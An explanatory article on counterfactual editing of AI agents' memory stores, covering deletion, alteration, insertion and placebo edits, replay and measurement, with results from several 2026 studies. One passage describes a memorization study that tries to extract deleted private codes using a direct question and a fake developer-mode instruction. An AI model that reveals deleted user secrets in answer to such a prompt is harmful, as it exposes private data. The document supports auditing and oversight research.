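# Counterfactual editing of agent memory to test whether stored content drives behaviour

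## What an agent's memory is and why its effect has to be tested

Counterfactual editing of agent memory tests whether the text an AI agent has stored affects what the agent does. An investigator deletes, changes or adds stored text, runs the agent again on the same task, and compares the two runs. An agent here is a language model run in a loop. The model takes an action, such as calling a search tool or executing a command, receives the result as text, and then takes the next action. The model's weights, the numbers that training produces, normally stay the same between tasks, and the model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time. Anything the agent needs to carry over to a later task must therefore be stored outside the model, and developers mostly store it as text. This text is the agent's memory store, and each separately stored item is an entry. In *Memory for Autonomous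 LLM Agents*, a survey of work since 2022, Du (2026) describes memory as the ability to keep, organise and selectively recall information across interactions, and counts coding agents and personal assistants among the applications that depend on it most.

A store of this kind appeals to people who supervise agents because they can read and correct it. But readable notes help them only to the extent that the notes drive the agent's behaviour. Correcting a false note achieves nothing if the agent was acting on something else. The same question arises after an agent has caused harm. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a harmful action and tries to identify which stored entries caused it.

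### What agents store

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the contents of memory by function. Factual memory holds knowledge the agent has gained from users and its surroundings, such as a customer's preferences. Experiential memory holds what the agent has learned from earlier tasks about solving problems, and working memory holds the plans and half-finished results of the current task. Actual stores can differ greatly. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) recorded a coding agent with three memory systems. MemGovern supplied a fixed collection of "experience cards" distilled from public discussions of software bugs. Mem0 extracted facts from the agent's own conversations, and TencentDB Agent Memory kept general working principles and a catalogue of procedures from earlier tasks.

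Research on editing memory also distinguishes between raw and condensed experience. Raw experience is a step-by-step record of what the agent saw, what it did and what came back during an earlier task. Condensed experience is a summary, rule or lesson drawn from such records. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) edits both kinds, taking raw experience only from successful attempts and condensed experience from both successes and failures. Condensing makes an experience shorter and easier to apply to other tasks, but it tends to remove the conditions under which the lesson held.

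Neither kind is parametric knowledge, which the model can produce from its weights without reading it in the input. A few systems do write new experience into the weights or the model's internal activations. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that such memories are hard to inspect and hard to edit one fact at a time, whereas a developer can revise or remove a single text entry without changing the rest. This makes counterfactual editing practical for text.

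### One note, from writing to action

A hypothetical coding agent maintains the software of an online shop. In its first session, it runs the shop's automated tests, and dozens fail. After some searching, it finds that the tests share one database and interfere with each other when they run at the same time. They all pass with the flag `--serial`, which runs them one at a time. The agent stores a note: "The tests share one database and fail when run in parallel; use `--serial`." Two weeks later, a user asks it to fix a rounding error in the discount calculation. The agent edits the code and runs the tests with `--serial`.

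The note is condensed experience. If the developer had kept a full record of the first session, that would be raw experience. Whatever the model learned in training about tests that share a database is parametric knowledge.

For the note to have caused that last command, six things had to happen. The agent had to write the note, and the store had to keep it intact. The retrieval step, which selects entries for the current task, had to include it. The system had to place its text in the model's input, the model had to use that text, and this use had to affect the command that the agent executed.

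A memory system can fail to store a fact, which leaves the agent nothing to retrieve. In Xu and colleagues' set-up, Mem0 left tool calls and their outputs out of the material it extracted entries from, so a flag that appeared only in an error message would not have been stored unless the agent repeated it in its own text. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tests agents on simulated office tasks that require a fact from an earlier session. When Mishra and Mishra replaced hand-written extraction patterns with a language model, success on IT tasks that needed several remembered facts fell from 1.00 to 0.40, because the general-purpose extractor missed facts that the patterns had caught.

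An entry can also lose its value after it is stored, because many systems merge and rewrite entries. A rewrite might reduce the example to "the tests can be unreliable", which is true but too vague to be useful. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* cites evidence that repeated rewriting by a language model at first improves a memory store and then makes it worse.

The agent may also fail to retrieve an entry it needs. A common method ranks entries by their similarity to the task, so a needed entry can rank low if it doesn't resemble the request. A request about discounts, for example, does not look much like a note about databases and flags. In *Causal Memory Policy*, Behnam and Wang (2026) found a median rank of 139 out of 291 for relevant entries that Mem0 had failed to retrieve.

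A selected entry is delivered only if its text was in the model's input, and systems often pass on just part of it. Xu and colleagues distinguish full exposure from clipped exposure, where a length limit cuts the entry short. If the cut falls just before `--serial`, the agent receives a description of the problem without the remedy. Some systems first show the agent only a preview or an index line.

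The model then has to use what it received, and often it does not. In one set of 55 episodes where the retrieved text contained the correct, updated fact, Mishra and Mishra found that the agent acted on it in 30. An agent may also follow only part of the retrieved advice. Xu and colleagues describe a run in which an agent repaired one comparison in the code as a card advised, but decided not to fix a second error that the card also recommended repairing, and the task failed.

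*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* groups the later steps into four conditions (preservation, access, utilisation and behavioural effect) and proposes the untested hypothesis that the least reliable condition limits the result. If so, improving the store may leave behaviour unchanged because a later step is the bottleneck. An overseer who opens the store and finds the `--serial` note has confirmed two of the six steps.

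### Why reading the log is not enough

Suppose the developer has a complete log of the discount task, including every input, output and tool result. The note is in the input at step one and the agent runs the command with `--serial` at step nine, but this sequence doesn't establish that the note led the agent to use the flag. The repository's README file may contain the same flag, and the agent may have opened that file at step four. The model may also have inferred from the database settings, or learned in training, that these tests should run one at a time, and `--serial` is an easy name to guess. In a run where the note arrives only partway through, the agent may have chosen the flag before reading it.

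Xu and colleagues developed a careful procedure for this kind of reading, called MemUse. It gives a second language model the recorded run and asks it to judge, for each delivered entry, whether later actions drew on it. The instructions to this judge include an example in which a function retries a failed download without pausing. An entry suggests a delay between attempts, and the agent adds one at step 7. The example has three versions, which differ only in what the record shows at step 4, before the entry was delivered. If the agent had already planned to add the delay, the judge credits the plan and finds no influence. If the agent had only asked whether the retries needed a delay, the judge marks the influence as undetermined, because the record doesn't show whether the action came from that open question or from the entry. If the agent had only printed the code, the judge credits the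 entry.

That last verdict warrants caution because the rules allow only sources that appear in the record before delivery as competing explanations, and expressly exclude outside knowledge. The judge will therefore credit the entry even if the model would have added a delay without it, as a competent programmer might well do. Xu and colleagues state that their verdicts describe observed behaviour, not a counterfactual effect on success, and that a finding of no influence means only that the record did not establish any influence.

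The agent's own account does not establish whether a note affected its behaviour either. The agent might write that it is using `--serial` because of an earlier note, but that explanation may be accurate or may be a justification after the fact. Zhao and colleagues note that researchers have raised the same doubt about the reasoning language models write before answering.

Choosing tasks carefully can rule out some of the competing explanations. Mishra and Mishra use facts that the model cannot know from training, such as the refund a shop agreed with one customer. An automated check confirms that the value is absent from the later session's inputs and that the agent cannot work it out with its tools. Agents without memory solved none of the tasks that depended on such facts, in any of the nine combinations of subject area and difficulty. In early runs, some agents paid the refund in the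 session that mentioned it, so the later session looked like a success of memory although the money had already gone out. Mishra and Mishra therefore count a success only when the required change takes place during the later session. Few real notes are as arbitrary as a refund amount, and for a guessable one such as the `--serial` note, the model's weights could still explain the behaviour.

Collecting more logs does not solve the problem, because the task affects both which entries the agent retrieves and how well it performs. Behnam and Wang treat this as a standard case of confounding. For example, if the agent retrieves the `--serial` note mainly for database jobs, and those are the hardest jobs in the repository, runs with the note will fail more often than runs without it. A developer who compares the two groups may then delete a useful note.

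### Observing and intervening

Tan and colleagues give a compact notation for the dependence at issue. Let M = {m₁, …, mₙ} be the memory store, where each mᵢ is a textual entry, and let q be the query, taken here to include the task and the rest of the current input. The retrieval step R selects a subset of the store, R(q, M). The agent f turns the query and the selected entries into an output y:

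y = f(q, R(q, M))

In the example, q contains the user's request and the repository's files, M contains the `--serial` note and other notes, and y is the command that runs the tests. The weights are part of f. When an agent works in many steps, the same relation holds at each step, so Hu and colleagues write each action as a function of the current observation, the retrieved memory and the task. The output y can stand for one action or for the whole run.

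Each competing explanation corresponds to a part of the formula. The README is part of q, a second note with the same advice would be another member of R(q, M), and the effect of training is part of f. A log records one y for one M, and many combinations of the three could have produced that y.

An intervention sets M to another value, M′, leaves q, R and f as they were, and runs the agent again:

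y′ = f(q, R(q, M′))

Here M′ could be the store without the `--serial` note. Behnam and Wang write this intervention as do(M), the usual notation in causal inference for a value that an investigator sets rather than observes. In runs that an investigator only observes, the circumstances that led the agent to use an entry may also have affected the outcome. When the investigator sets the store and holds the task fixed, those circumstances cannot explain a difference in outcome. Zhao and colleagues define an agent's faithfulness to its experience in these terms, as the degree to which its behaviour changes when someone alters the experience it receives.

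*Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies the idea to search agents, with retrieved documents in place of memory entries. The experiment deletes one of the ten documents a search returned and replays the run from that step with the other nine. It reuses the logged steps before that point, so the two histories are identical up to the deletion. The paper attributes any later difference in the agent's behaviour to the missing document alone. This is the right comparison, but the attribution is safe only if the agent would have behaved the same way again with all ten documents. Many agents choose their words partly at random, so two runs with the same M can differ.

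In the formula, the store affects the output only through R. An edit that leaves the retrieved text unchanged, so that R(q, M′) = R(q, M), therefore cannot affect y, however useful the entry would have been to an agent that saw it. Behnam and Wang prove a version of this result, and 52.2% of their random changes to the store left the retrieved text unchanged. They calculate an entry's value for a given query by multiplying the probability that retrieval selects it by the effect it has once selected. Suppose the `--serial` note is retrieved in one out of five tasks that involve running tests, and that when retrieved it raises the share of correct commands from 40% to 90%. Averaged over all five tasks, keeping the note in the store adds 10 percentage points. In the four tasks where it is not retrieved, deleting it changes nothing, just as deleting a worthless note would.

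Their argument assumes that the store has no other path to the output. This held in their experiments because the model received only a question and the retrieved text. A coding agent also changes its environment. If it once copied `--serial` into a script in the repository, the flag is now part of q, and deleting the note will not remove it. To show what would have happened if the note had never existed, a rerun must therefore restore the files as well as edit the memory.

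## How to delete, alter or insert a memory entry

Deleting a note from an agent's memory removes its advice, but it also shortens the input, may remove a heading, and may lead retrieval to put another entry in the note's place. Researchers therefore use several kinds of edit, each of which changes some of these features and keeps others. The table applies them to the online shop's note, "The tests share one database and fail when run in parallel; use `--serial`."

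| Edit | What the agent has afterwards |
|---|---|
| Full deletion | No note and no heading |
| Emptying | The heading "Notes from earlier work:" with nothing below it |
| Filler | The heading, then "*** ... ###" |
| Irrelevant text | The heading, then "Product photos should be 800 pixels wide." |
| Changed value | The same note, but ending "use `--one-by-one`" |
| Reversed advice | "The tests have separate databases and can run in parallel; do not use `--serial`." |
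| Paraphrase | "Run the tests one at a time with `--serial`, because they all use the same database." |
| Reordering | The full record of the first session, with its steps out of order |
| Insertion | The original note, given to an agent that never wrote it |
| Unrelated change (placebo) | The original note, and a new detail in a note about email templates |

### Removing or replacing the content

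Full deletion is the closest match to what a developer does when cleaning up a store. But it also removes the heading and shortens the input, so a change in behaviour may not be due to the missing advice. Zhao and colleagues therefore test both a full removal and an emptied version, which keeps an introductory line such as "Here are two examples of successful trajectories:" but leaves out the examples. If only the full removal changes behaviour, the agent was responding to the heading or to the presence of a section. The emptied version has its own problem, because it introduces notes that are missing. The shop's agent might go looking for them, find the flag in the README, and behave as though it had read the note.

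Replacing an entry with filler keeps its place occupied and tests whether any text there would have the same effect. Zhao and colleagues replace each lesson with strings of punctuation. In their printed example, a few symbols replace full sentences, so the edit shortens the input as well. A model may also interpret the symbols as file damage and become more cautious.

Irrelevant text looks undamaged, so it better tests whether the topic matters. Zhao and colleagues replace lessons about searching Wikipedia with remarks such as "Literature contains various genres and styles." They replace raw experience with the record of an unrelated task. The example they print of such a record opens with a question about someone's birthplace, continues with searches for two mathematicians, and ends with the answer "yes". An agent that imitates it will do badly because the record is incoherent, so a fall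 in performance could overstate how much the original record had helped.

A test that inserts wrong text into memory also needs a comparison run with no memory. *REM* (2026), a study of memory for coding agents, tested an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 99 tasks. The agent solved 23 with a wrong summary and 23 with an oracle (best-case) summary. It solved 23, 26 and 25 in three runs without memory, so there is no sign that either summary helped. Without those runs, the equal scores could have meant that both summaries helped equally. Each summary condition was run only once, so a small effect is still possible.

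### Changing the advice or its form

A changed value can show up clearly in the agent's commands. If the note is edited to recommend `--one-by-one`, an invented flag, and the agent types it, the flag probably did not come from the README or the model's weights. Checking only whether the tests passed can miss this effect. The test program rejects the unknown flag, but the agent can read the error message, find `--serial` elsewhere and still finish the job.

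The new value in an altered entry should be plausible. Zhao and colleagues describe corrupting a lesson by changing its key parts, for example by inverting a causal relation or replacing a verb. But their printed example replaces single words with markers such as "CORRUPTED_842" and leaves most of the advice intact, including the recommendation to look up an exact name when search results conflict. If an agent ignored the markers and followed the rest, its behaviour would not change, even though it had used the entry.

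Some memory systems keep the old value when given a new one. Behnam and Wang examined 11,651 entries that Mem0 had written from 55 conversation histories and found that the system had only added entries, never updating or deleting any. If a developer tried to correct the flag by telling such a system the new value, both versions would remain in the store, and the experiment would test how the agent handles a contradiction.

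Reversing the advice tests whether the agent follows what an entry recommends and not just its topic. The result can be ambiguous for two reasons. The reversed note in the table still contains the string `--serial`, and a model may use the flag only because it has read it. The agent may also read the note, see that the tests fail in parallel, and reject the advice. Its final command is then the same as before, even though it considered the note.

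A paraphrase changes an entry's wording but keeps its advice, so behaviour should stay the same. A change suggests that the agent was responding to wording or length, provided the paraphrase did not alter the content. For example, "Run the tests with `--serial`" drops the reason for the flag, which the agent would need if someone later gave each test its own database. *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (2026) studies a related change of form, comparing text that names a stored record by its identifier with text that gives a reason for selecting it. Paraphrase and reversal work best together, because a reversal can change the advice while keeping most of the words.

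Reordering applies mainly to raw experience. Zhao and colleagues shuffle the steps within a record to test whether the agent relies on their order. They do not shuffle condensed lessons, which have no fixed order. In their example, the shuffled record begins with "Answer is CORRECT", but the steps keep their original numbers, so a model could restore the order. An investigator should remove the step numbers before shuffling the shop agent's first session.

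### Adding an entry, and changing an unrelated one

Insertion tests whether an entry can change the behaviour of an agent that lacks it. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) tests this at single decisions by saving the model's context partway through a task, adding a stored lesson, and comparing the probability of the model's preferred action before and after. One lesson, meant to prevent an error, cut the probability of "open" from 0.935 to 0.005 and made "heat" the top choice. Of two navigation hints inserted at the same saved point, one raised the probability of "go to" from 0.835 to 0.995. The other lowered it to 0.148, made "look" the top choice, and failed the method's admission check.

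Shifts of this size show that text can influence a decision once it is in the input. They do not show whether retrieval would ever return that text or whether it would improve the task's outcome. Insertion also cannot show that an agent's own note caused an earlier action, because a note that can change behaviour in one setting may have been unnecessary in another.

The effect of an inserted entry may depend on when the agent sees it. *REM* places a retrieved document in a file that the agent reads first. It also shows the agent a detailed record of earlier code edits, but only for one turn after the agent's first failed test. Variants keep the record in view for the rest of the run or attach it when the agent first edits the source code.

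An entry's effect may also depend on the task. *ConMem* (2026) decides whether to keep a candidate entry by comparing responses with and without it on three constructed requests. One request needs the entry, one is unrelated to it, and one describes changed circumstances in which applying it would be a mistake. For the `--serial` note, the third request might involve a repository whose tests now have separate databases.

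An unrelated change serves as a placebo. The investigator adds a detail to the note about email templates and reruns the discount task. If the agent then drops `--serial` as often as it does after the real deletion, random variation between runs or sensitivity to any change in the text could explain both results, and the investigator has learned nothing about the advice from the deletion. The comparison is fair only if the model receives the changed text. If retrieval never selects the email note, the model's input is the same as before, and the placebo can measure only random variation. The placebo edit should also be about as long as the real edit and sit in a similar place in the input.

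### Editing the store or the delivered text

An edit to the store replaces M with M′ in the formula y = f(q, R(q, M)), and retrieval runs again. An edit to the delivered text leaves the store alone. The investigator records what retrieval selected, C = R(q, M), changes it to C′, and gives that to the model directly:

y′ = f(q, C′)

Developers who want to know what would happen if the system no longer had an entry can edit the store. Editing the delivered text, as Zhao and colleagues do, shows whether the model uses what it has received.

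Several edits in the table have different effects at the two levels. If an investigator replaces the `--serial` note in the store with a sentence about product photos, retrieval will probably not select it for a task about code, so the edit acts as a deletion. A paraphrase in the store may rank higher or lower than the original. Behaviour could then change because the entry is newly retrieved or no longer retrieved, even if the wording itself has no effect on the model.

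Behnam and Wang compared randomly editing the memory store with reserving some places in the model's input for randomly chosen entries. At the same cost, the store edits produced 940 distinct sets of delivered text and the reserved places produced 3,939. The reserved places also made it easier to distinguish entries that a question required from those it did not, raising the score from 0.54 to 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gain was largest for entries that ordinary retrieval never selected and almost disappeared for those it selected at least 80% of the time.

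### What fills the gap

Many systems deliver a fixed number of entries, so deleting one brings in another. Suppose the shop's agent receives the five highest-ranked notes and the `--serial` note is third. If that note is deleted from the store, the sixth-ranked note enters the set, and the test compares the effects of those two notes. If the sixth note tells the agent to use a single worker, behaviour may not change, even if the agent had been following the `--serial` note closely. If it is an outdated tip recommending parallel runs, the agent may do worse, and the investigator will attribute the decline to the loss of the `--serial` note when the replacement caused it.

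Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, proves a related limit for anyone who tries to estimate the value of entries from logs. In the simplest version of the argument, each delivered entry i adds a fixed amount vᵢ to a baseline chance of success b. With five entries per task, the predicted success rate is

b + (the sum of the five delivered values)

Raising every entry's value by 0.02 and lowering the baseline by 0.10 leaves every prediction unchanged, because each task includes exactly five entries. The log can therefore determine at most the differences between entries' values, and adding more five-entry tasks does not help. Across 55 configurations of fourteen standard benchmarks, Behnam found no entry whose value the log determined.

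Deleting a note has the same limit if retrieval refills its slot, because the test then measures v₃ − v₆. To measure v₃ alone, the investigator has to vary how many entries the agent receives, for instance by removing the note from the delivered text and leaving four. That shortens the input, so a run with filler or irrelevant text in the fifth slot is a useful check. For a developer deciding whether to delete a note, v₃ − v₆ may be the right measure, since the deployed system would also refill the slot. Behnam and Wang deliberately define an entry's effect this way, with the next-ranked entry taking its slot.

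### Copies that survive deletion

Deleted content may still be in the store, because memory systems write new entries from old ones. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) ran such a system on a set of conversations, and the system derived 967 entries from 2,795 turns. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that the usual methods of forgetting either lower an entry's rank over time or delete the object the user can see, and that both leave derived copies in place. If the shop's agent has also written a weekly summary that includes "run tests serially", deleting the original note may not change the agent's behaviour.

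*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the website of the software company Workday, measures how much content survives different kinds of deletion. The researchers hid random codes in chat histories, in sentences like "my private session token is XQ7-VIOLET-3829". There were about 5.6 billion possible codes, so an agent could hardly guess one or have learned it in training. After deleting a code, they tried to get it back with a direct question, a request for everything the agent recalled about the user, and a fake developer-mode instruction. Their Forgetting Residue Score is the expected share of deleted codes that the agent still reproduces exactly. They calculate it separately for original records and summaries and report the worse score.

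The deletion methods fall into five ordered levels. The scores below are for the model Gemma 3 12B with two kinds of memory store, one that keeps the original records and one that condenses each session into key facts.

| Step | What happens to the content | Residue, original records | Residue, key facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No operation | Everything stays | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Raw only | The original text goes; its search index and the summary stay | 0.00 | 0.21 |
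| Raw plus re-summarise | The system also rewrites the affected summaries from the cleaned text | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Full purge | The system removes the content everywhere and drops empty entries | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Tombstone | A redaction marker replaces the content everywhere | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With key-fact summaries, deleting only the original text left the score at 0.21, the same as deleting nothing. Summarising the sessions had already removed most of the codes, and deleting the original text removed none of those that could still be recovered. GPT-4o-mini scored similarly, with 0.20 before deletion and 0.22 after. The deletion tests used only 50 chat histories, and the score counts only exact matches, so it would miss a paraphrase, which is how a coding note would probably survive.

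Purging an entry and replacing it with a tombstone (a redaction marker) leave the same content in memory, but with a tombstone the agent can see that something was there. A heading left above an emptied section has a similar effect. Purging is therefore the better choice for testing how the agent behaves without the entry.

Searching the store for the deleted string is not enough to confirm a deletion. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had seen a secret before its source record was deleted with otherwise identical agents that had never seen it. On two sets of 200 cases, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recovered the secret from a surviving summary 68% and 64% of the time, while the agents that had never seen it recovered none. These summaries joined the original records word for word, so the figures do not show how often an ordinary summary preserves a detail.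 In another test, the complete secret appeared nowhere, but its parts remained in separate entries with a public rule for combining them. Three models reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases.

Saleh and colleagues reduced recovery to zero by removing or rebuilding every summary that drew on the deleted record. This worked because their system kept a complete list of each summary's sources. DeLLM, the system in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), also uses a record of which text came from which. But *Forget the Lineage* points out that a language model can carry a detail from one summary to the next without the store recording it. The paper also reports that version 2.2.1 of Mem0 writes the old text of a deleted entry to a history table. That copy is a privacy problem, but it can affect the agent's behaviour only if something puts it back into the model's input.

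### When the agent keeps writing

The agent's actions can also copy an entry's content into new entries. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a loop in which a stored rule shapes how an agent carries out a task, the record of that task enters memory, and the agent derives a new rule from the record. The new rule can repeat an error in the old one even if the agent never saw the old rule while writing it. Deleting the old rule leaves the record and the new rule in place. Wang and colleagues found associations between earlier and later rules that fit this account, but they do not claim to have shown that the loop is inevitable.

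This makes the effect of an entry ambiguous in any agent that continues to write memory. Let e be 1 if the `--serial` note is present and 0 if it is absent, and let L(e) be the later entries that the agent writes in each case. Y(e, L) is the success rate on a task some weeks later. The total effect lets later memory change:

total effect = Y(1, L(1)) − Y(0, L(0))

The direct effect holds later memory as it was:

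direct effect = Y(1, L(1)) − Y(0, L(1))

The total effect of a note minus its direct effect, Y(0, L(1)) − Y(0, L(0)), is the part that runs through later entries. Suppose the agent uses the right flag in 90% of runs with its full memory. When the investigator deletes only the original note just before the task, the rate is 85%. When the investigator goes back to the day of the note, deletes it, and reruns the intervening weeks, the rate is 45%. The direct effect is 5 percentage points and the total effect is 45, so 40 points came through entries that the note helped to create.

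A developer tidying the store needs the direct effect. Someone investigating how a bad rule came to dominate an agent's behaviour needs the total effect. Measuring the total effect takes much more work because it requires restoring the files and replaying the whole history.

Saleh and colleagues isolated the effect of one later write. After an agent had recovered a deleted secret, they split the run into a branch that could save the secret to memory and a branch that could not, then asked for the secret in a fresh session. In one set of 76 cases, Qwen produced the secret 64 times without the write and 76 times with it, so most of the recall came from text already in the store. On the corresponding sets, the write made no difference for Mistral and very slightly lowered recall for Phi-3, so its effect varies with the model.

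### U-Fuzz, an automated system for such edits

Meng, Tang and colleagues (2026) automate many of these steps in *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong*. Their system, U-Fuzz, adapts fuzzing, a method of testing software with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. It looks for cases in which an agent has a correct memory but uses it wrongly.

U-Fuzz starts from a checkpoint of the memory after a normal series of conversations and pairs it with a question. It then changes either the question or the memory, never both in the same step. A change to the question may reword it, ask about a different stored fact, or ask for something the memory does not contain. There are three operations on memory:

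- An update gives an existing fact a new value. "Emma lives in Chicago" becomes "Emma now lives in Seattle", and the question "Where does Emma live?" stays the same. U-Fuzz records a failure if retrieval misses the new value or ranks the old one above it.
- A deletion removes a fact, including every entry that supports it when the aim is to make the question unanswerable. It is a failure if the system still retrieves or uses the deleted text.
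- An unrelated change adds or alters something else, such as "Bob prefers skiing". It is a failure if the answer about Emma, or the evidence behind it, changes. This is the placebo edit, used as a test in its own right.

The original and edited versions run on separate copies of the memory, so that an entry the agent writes while answering in one run doesn't affect the other. If a system does not allow copying, U-Fuzz recreates the checkpoint by replaying the conversations in a new session.

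Every edit must pass a validity check before the agent runs. After an update, the new value must belong to the same person and attribute, and the system must treat it as current, although it may keep the old value as history. For a deletion, the target must exist beforehand and be gone or inactive afterwards. An unrelated change must leave the evidence for the question untouched. If the store cannot be inspected, U-Fuzz accepts a success message from the memory system or an operation log. It does not query the agent about the fact, since the agent's recall is the behaviour under test. For reworded questions, U-Fuzz lists the details that must not change and compares them afterwards. A language model's judgement of whether the meaning is the same can be grounds for rejecting a rewording, but is never enough to accept one. The same check would suit paraphrases of stored notes.

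For questions about missing information, U-Fuzz uses only facts that a model could not have learned in training, as Mishra and Mishra did. One example is the budget code of an invented project called Orion. Meng and colleagues state this restriction only for missing information, but an investigator who deletes an entry would want it too, because an agent that already knew the fact could answer correctly without the entry.

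The tests ran four memory systems on two collections of long conversations, LoCoMo (8,000 valid runs) and LongMemEval-S (4,000 valid runs). The table shows the number of distinct failures, averaged over three repetitions.

| Memory system | LoCoMo, memory edits only | LoCoMo, all edits | LongMemEval-S, memory edits only | LongMemEval-S, all edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 27.0 | 45.3 | 28.7 | 40.3 |
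| A-Mem | 48.3 | 73.3 | 45.3 | 66.3 |
| Graphiti | 51.3 | 62.0 | 42.7 | 53.0 |
| MemOS | 27.3 | 53.7 | 26.0 | 42.7 |

Random edits exposed far fewer failures, between 12.7 and 21.7 per system on LoCoMo. Graphiti was the only system in which memory edits exposed more failures than changes to the question did. Meng and colleagues attribute this to Graphiti's design. It stores facts as a graph, and an update or deletion can change the graph's structure and therefore later retrieval.

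U-Fuzz steers towards new retrieval patterns and counts each distinct failure once, so 45.3 failures in 8,000 runs does not mean that Mem0 fails in about 0.6% of ordinary use. The counts also mix retrieval failures with behavioural ones. An update counts as a failure when the old address ranks above the new one, even if the agent then answers "Seattle". An answer that shifts after an unrelated change may reflect random variation between the two runs.

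In a separate experiment, Meng and colleagues hid the retrieved entries and judged only the final answers, using Mem0 and Graphiti with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. U-Fuzz still found more failures than random edits or edits that a language model chose freely. Without the retrieved text, though, it is impossible to tell from a wrong answer whether the memory system returned the wrong entry or the model misused the right one.

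## How to run the comparison and measure a change in behaviour

To test an edit, an investigator needs two versions of the agent that start from the same point and differ only in the edited text. For an edit to the memory store, that point lies just before retrieval. For an edit to delivered text, it lies just after retrieval and before the agent's next action. The procedure has five steps:

1. Save everything the next action could depend on: the model version and its settings, the instructions, the tool descriptions, the message history, the memory store, and any files or databases the tools can reach.
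2. Copy this saved state and check that the copies match it.
3. Edit the memory in one copy and confirm that nothing else has changed.
4. Run both versions several times, each time from a fresh copy, so that no run finds files or notes left by another.
5. Compare the outcomes, using a measure and a number of runs chosen in advance.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses this kind of replay to test corrections to an agent's actions. Its agents handle refunds, orders and stock in a simulated online shop. To restore the state before a given step, it repeats every recorded action from the beginning and checks that each result matches the log byte for byte. This works because the simulation is deterministic, so the same actions always produce the same results. In a real shop, the agent cannot unsend an email, and the delivery company's website may show something different on a second visit.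 *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) therefore excludes real tools with side effects and demonstrates the method with mock tools. Mock tools that only play back recorded results have nothing to return if the edited agent makes a call that the original agent never made.

### Why the unedited agent must run again

The original log records only one of the runs that could have happened, so comparing the edited runs with it can mislead, though it would save half the work. Canale and Soulis restarted 65 recorded successes at the first irreversible action, such as a refund, and let the agent continue five times with nothing changed. In 24 of them, fewer than four of the five reruns succeeded. If an investigator had deleted a note before rerunning one of those tasks, a failure would have looked like the result of the deletion.

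The remedy is to subtract the success rate of unedited reruns. For a memory edit with k runs of each version, the estimated effect is

effect = (successes in k edited runs) / k − (successes in k unedited runs) / k

Canale and Soulis use k = 5 and call the unedited reruns a placebo. These reruns measure only chance variation, unlike a placebo edit, so a good experiment includes both.

*CausalFlow* (2026) illustrates the risk of leaving out the unedited reruns. It tries K corrections to a step in a failed run and counts the step as responsible if any of them leads to success. Suppose the agent would succeed in 20% of reruns without any correction, and five corrections all have no effect. The chance that at least one rerun succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, so this rule would usually count a step as responsible when it had nothing to do with the failure.

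The unedited reruns must also start at the same step as the edited ones. Shah points out that rerunning an agent from step k redraws every random choice after k. An early, irrelevant step can therefore appear to affect the outcome, because restarting there gives the agent another chance at the decision that mattered. If the edited agent restarts at step one and the unedited agent at step eight, the edited run also redraws random choices that the unedited run keeps, so a difference in behaviour may not come from the memory edit.

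### What a shared random seed controls

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports on 60,000 runs of coding agents on a benchmark of 500 software problems. The researchers ran each configuration ten times without changing it, and the gap between its best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word), and at 0 the model should always pick the most probable one. Some variation remained because small rounding differences depend on how the computer groups and orders its calculations.

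In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model wrote the same 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file, put its code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

A random seed fixes the sequence of random numbers that the model draws. Giving both versions the same seed can make a comparison much more precise. Suppose the shop's agent adds `--serial` with probability 0.7 when it has the note and 0.5 when it does not. The software draws a number between 0 and 1 and adds the flag if the number is below the relevant probability. If the two runs share that number, they differ only when it falls between 0.5 and 0.7, which happens in 20% of pairs and matches the size of the effect. If each run draws its own number, they differ in 50% of pairs, mostly by chance.

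This advantage lasts only while both runs use the same random number for the same decision. If the agent with the note writes one extra token before the command, every later number applies to a different decision in each run. Shah describes matching random numbers across runs as hard once their contexts diverge, and leaves it as a future refinement. A seed also doesn't control a website's response or how long a tool takes. On a model that many customers share, a seed may not even guarantee the same output for the same input, although Shah found that a local model handling one request at a time did repeat exactly. With such a model, the investigator must change the seed between repetitions, because reruns with the same seed would be identical.

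### What to measure

Developers usually care about final success, and software can often check it without a model's judgement. Canale and Soulis compare the final state of the simulated shop with the correct one, down to the cent for each refund. But this measure misses changes in behaviour that don't affect the outcome, as when the agent tries the invented flag `--one-by-one` and then recovers. Success also depends on everything that happens after the edited text has had its effect, which adds noise.

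Measuring the first action after the edit leaves less time for chance differences to build up, but it can miss a later effect. The shop's agent will probably open the discount code first whether or not it has a note about tests. For this note, a better measure is whether the later tool call that runs the tests includes `--serial` in its arguments. An investigator who chooses the argument in advance can count it in every run. The investigator should separately count runs that never reach the tests, since an edit might also change whether the agent tests its work at all.

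The probability that the model assigns to an answer can reveal effects too small to change its usual choice. If deleting the note lowers the probability of `--serial` from 0.99 to 0.80, most runs will still use the flag, and ten runs of each version may show no difference. Reading the probability avoids this sampling noise at that decision. This requires access to the model's probabilities, which some providers do not give, and a saved context in which the model is about to write the command. It also covers only the wordings that are measured, so a model that sets the same option in a configuration file would appear not to have followed the note.

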